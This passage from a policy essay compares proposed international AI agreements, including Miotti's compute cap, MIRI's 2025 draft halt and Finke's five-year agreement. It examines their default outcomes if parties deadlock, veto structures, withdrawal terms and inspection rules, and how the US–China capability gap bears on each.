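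That morning, Trump told Fox News that the Chinese say they would stop building if the United States cut its arsenal by 2,000 weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). This is only his account of their position, but a laggard that is catching up and not yet bound by a treaty can be expected to ask the leader for concessions in return for a limit. Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the two larger powers make deep cuts before it joins talks.

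If China negotiates while its arsenal is still growing, it should prefer a short treaty or a common ceiling that it can build up to. The United States and Russia should want a long treaty that preserves their lead. Each country's opening proposal would test the argument better than the three treaties that ended, because it would show what that government wanted before anyone knew the outcome of the arms race.

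## Which defaults do proposed AI agreements choose?

Researchers, not governments, have written the most detailed proposals for an agreement to limit AI. The main ones would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Training the most capable models takes thousands of expensive chips, which inspectors can find and count. The proposals differ in what happens if the parties later disagree about whether to keep the cap.

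*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an early draft, proposes a ban on AI systems whose training takes more than 10²⁴ computing operations. The draft sets no end date. A party can leave on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, much as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The parties would review the cap every year, and an international agency could lift the cap on compelling evidence that the agency could build human-level AI safely. But the parties promise only to negotiate the creation of that agency, and the draft gives no voting rule for the reviews.

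The brief for a student drafting competition in the same year specified a stronger default, under which the treaty would not expire until everyone agreed that it was safe and ethical to resume large-scale AI research. This would give every state a reverse veto like the one in the Security Council, so a single government could keep the ban in force against the wishes of all the others.

Two later proposals say more about how an agreement would end.

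| Proposal | If the parties agree on nothing | Who can change that | Notice to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap (2023) | The cap continues | Unclear, though a future agency could lift the cap | 6 months |
| Competition brief (2023) | The ban continues | All states together | None mentioned |
| Halt on superintelligence (2025) | The halt continues | The United States and China together | 12 months, and the state gives up its AI chips |
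| Five-year agreement (2026) | The agreement ends | All parties, or a smaller group they choose | 4 months |

### A halt that either great power can prolong

The halt in the third row comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. The draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and restricts research that would make training more efficient.

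The agreement has unlimited duration. It is run by an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The Council can change the agreement only if all its members agree, so either country can keep the limits in place for as long as it likes. Other parties can suggest amendments but cannot vote on them. A smaller party could therefore face new duties that it never accepted, and could avoid them only by withdrawing.

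An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, spread power more widely. A majority of its 15-seat council could change the cap or order an inspection, even over American or Chinese objections. Changes to the main articles needed every party's acceptance, so even the smallest member could have blocked an end to the halt. The 2025 paper removes the small states' veto and gives the two largest AI powers a veto over everything. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects geopolitical realities and keeps the agreement flexible by limiting how many states must approve a change.

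### What a departing state would have to give up

A state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and cite extraordinary events. During that year it must help the others certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI afterwards. It must hand over or permanently disable its equipment for making advanced chips, along with every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Even after it leaves, the other parties may sabotage, seize or bomb its AI facilities if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

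Under most treaties, a state that withdraws escapes the limits but suffers some loss by leaving. Under this draft, however, a state that follows the exit rules loses the means to do what the limits had prevented. Suppose a government expects to gain 5 from training larger models and already gets 8 from running existing models on its chips. It would gain 5 if it could simply leave, but if it leaves by the rules, it gains nothing and loses the 8. A state would therefore have little reason to give notice unless it planned to break the exit rules.

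The lost chips would be hard to replace. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML builds.

These terms would bind a small state much more tightly than the United States or China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. A threat to bomb data centres would be even less credible against a country with a large nuclear arsenal. The draft's articles on the Council and on withdrawal do not suspend a departing member's veto, so China or the United States could block the Council's decisions during its notice year.

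Scher and colleagues mention stronger devices that they left out of the draft. The two countries could install switches in each other's chip clusters to shut them down permanently. Or manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. The licence would build a lapse default into the hardware, because a departing state's chips would stop working once the other governments stopped renewing it.

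Making withdrawal difficult can also discourage a cautious state from signing. Replying to comments online, one of the draft's authors admitted having little confidence in its withdrawal terms but expected states to join anyway, because outsiders would lose access to AI chips and risk sabotage. That is a good answer for a small state facing a coalition of the United States and China, but it does not explain why those two would sign, because the coalition would not exist until they did.

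### The complaint about a missing exit plan

The halt is supposed to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest possible tests, including a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), an expert consensus on the methods, and a single AI project under global monitoring. They leave the details open, and the draft's articles contain none of these tests.

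Critics who would rather slow AI development than halt it complain that the draft has no real exit plan and would hold back the safety research needed to end the halt. Some of them have also run war games of similar regimes, which they say often broke down. Defenders reply that the Council can judge the evidence when researchers produce it, and that a detailed test written today would be guesswork.

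The defenders are probably right about a detailed test. But leaving out tests altogether strengthens each country's reverse veto, because a government that wanted to keep its rival from resuming could refuse year after year without having to say what was still missing.

### Five years to write the conditions

Finke tries to fill this gap with a temporary agreement among the NATO countries and China. Its cap on computing power would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would draft conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harmful social upheaval, and the parties would then vote on them.

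| What the parties approve after five years | What happens to the cap |
|---|---|
| The conditions | It stays until the conditions are met |
| Only an extension | It stays for two more years |
| Neither | It ends |

The last row takes some interpretation because Finke writes that parties who cannot agree on conditions may extend the agreement "or terminate it", which could mean that ending it also needs a decision. But he starts from an agreement that ends after five years, so it would naturally lapse if the parties deadlocked. Negotiators would need to specify what happens in a deadlock, given that governments argued for years over a similar gap in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

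If every party must agree, any one of the 33 can block the conditions or the extension. A government that wants the cap to end can bring that about by refusing both, so a government that wants it to continue will have to accept easier conditions than it would like in order to get the other 32 signatures. The two-year extension eases this problem a little if everyone accepts it, but the parties face the same choice in year seven, when no further extension is available.

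Once the parties approve conditions, the default reverses, and the cap continues until the new organisation decides they have been met. This works like a trigger termination. The conditions can be worded in a way that creates hidden new vetoes, and Finke gives two examples. If relaxation depends on a period without serious AI incidents, someone who wants to keep the cap could cause an incident. If it depends on a joint global AI project that a certain state must join, that state can keep the cap in force by staying out.

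Finke also suggests that a chosen group of parties could make the decision if unanimity looks too unlikely. If the group were the United States and China, the other 31 states would lose their vetoes, but the two that matter most would keep theirs. If the group could outvote China, China could be bound by conditions it had rejected, and it might leave.

Members could leave Finke's proposed agreement fairly easily. He assumes that no member can shut down another's chips, so the main penalty for leaving would be damage to the departing member's reputation. He allows withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long and an outsider might match that. The notice period is shorter than in about 70 per cent of the 86 international agreements he uses for comparison. If no outsider could catch up,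 he would drop the right to withdraw.

Nobody can dispute when a fixed date arrives, but the date does not depend on whether AI has become any safer. Finke warns that developers would use the last years to prepare, and his construction figures make that warning more serious. The quickest plans for the very largest data centres allow 12 months, so a company could build one in the fifth year without breaking a cap that covers only training, then start a huge training run on the day the cap ended. Finke adds that a known expiry date would give companies and other interested groups an obvious moment to lobby governments against renewal.

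### Separate defaults for the cap, the threshold and inspections

The 2025 draft's ban on large training runs has no end date, but it could weaken because some of the decisions that make it effective need new agreement between the United States and China.

| Part of the 2025 draft | If the two countries disagree |
|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | It continues |
| Threshold of 10²⁴ operations | It stays the same |
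| Emergency cut in the threshold | It ends after 30 days |
| Challenge inspection of a suspected site | It does not take place |
| New director-general or budget | Neither gets approval |

The threshold matters most, because a fixed number becomes a looser limit as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a training run at the cap would after *t* years match a present-day run of this size:

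**Equivalent run = 10²⁴ × 3^t operations**

After five years the factor would be 243. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to prevent this, but nobody can be sure how well they would work, and Finke's cap has no such restrictions. A government that wants looser limits can therefore gain from deadlock, even under a permanent treaty, by refusing to lower the number. The head of the draft's technical body could lower it at once in an emergency, but either country could undo the cut by withholding approval for 30 days. Miotti's draft states that thresholds will need to fall but sets no schedule. If the threshold fell automatically each year unless both countries agreed to stop it, deadlock would favour the stricter side.

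Inspections have the opposite default from the ban. The draft lets inspectors visit a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country, but only if the whole Council approves. China and the United States could therefore each block visits to sites on their own territory. Each might still approve some visits so that the other would do the same. When they don't, each must rely on its own intelligence services. The earlier version avoided this problem by letting a majority of the Council order an inspection.

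Routine monitoring of declared chip clusters needs no new vote, so it is harder to shut down than the UN expert panels that Russia closed. But the technical body that coordinates the monitoring depends on a budget and a director-general that both countries must approve, and the draft's article on the Council does not provide for a caretaker director-general or an automatic budget if they fail to agree.

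In the earlier version, a developer that asked to run a medium-sized training project could go ahead by default if the agency did not answer within 30 days, although the agency could give itself more time.

### Is China catching up?

Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Other estimates vary, partly because they measure different things.

China narrowed the gap with the US on AI test scores for much of 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent by October, but the newspaper is state-run and may have used a different measure. Percentages can also mislead, because the gap shrinks as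 the best models approach full marks on a test, even if the leader is as many months ahead as before.

Measured in months, the evidence is less favourable to China. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, compared with three months in an earlier Epoch AI average. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, but this lag is only a rough guide to the gap between the countries. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and shows the lag falling from almost 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones, so published scores may overstate the open models' abilities.

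The gap could also start to widen. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one). This is a forecast, and the scores up to October show the gap closing.

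### What each default would mean for the two countries

A halt on training would make today's gap between models less important. If the halt later lapsed, the country with more available chips and data centres could advance faster. American companies have plenty of Nvidia chips, while export controls limit Chinese companies' access to them, so the United States would have the advantage if the agreement ended soon.

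Under Finke's five-year agreement, the outcome of extension talks would depend largely on Chinese chipmaking. If China still had far fewer chips than the United States in year five, it would fear a lapse more than Washington would and would have to make concessions, perhaps by accepting Washington's preferred conditions. If China had caught up, Washington would have to make the concessions. Expecting China's chip industry to succeed should therefore lead Beijing to favor the end date and Washington to resist it.

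A permanent halt would protect China from an American sprint and spare the United States from bargaining with a stronger China in five years. The 2025 draft also bans research into more efficient chips, which might preserve much of the American advantage in hardware. But Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. That would be a large concession for a US government that expects to pull further ahead.

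How much each government fears AI could matter more in renewal talks than which one is ahead. If the agreement lapses by default, the government that takes the danger more seriously would have to make the concessions, even if it leads in both models and chips. Governments would then have a reason to play down the danger in public before a renewal date. Much of that incentive disappears if the agreement continues by default, at least while both governments prefer staying in it to leaving.

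Countries outside the agreement limit how long either plan can last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years, well short of Finke's five. Unless other countries join or the members hold them back, both powers might want to leave before the first vote on renewal.

Official talks do not appear to have addressed how long an agreement would last. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an understanding that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. An unwritten understanding has no end date or notice period,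 and either government can drop it with few consequences.

Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on AI. In November, the prime minister's office listed human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use as topics, but did not mention how long the commitments would last. Scher and colleagues attach a six-stage plan to their draft. It starts with joint declarations, and the two powers do not negotiate a ban on large training runs until the third stage.
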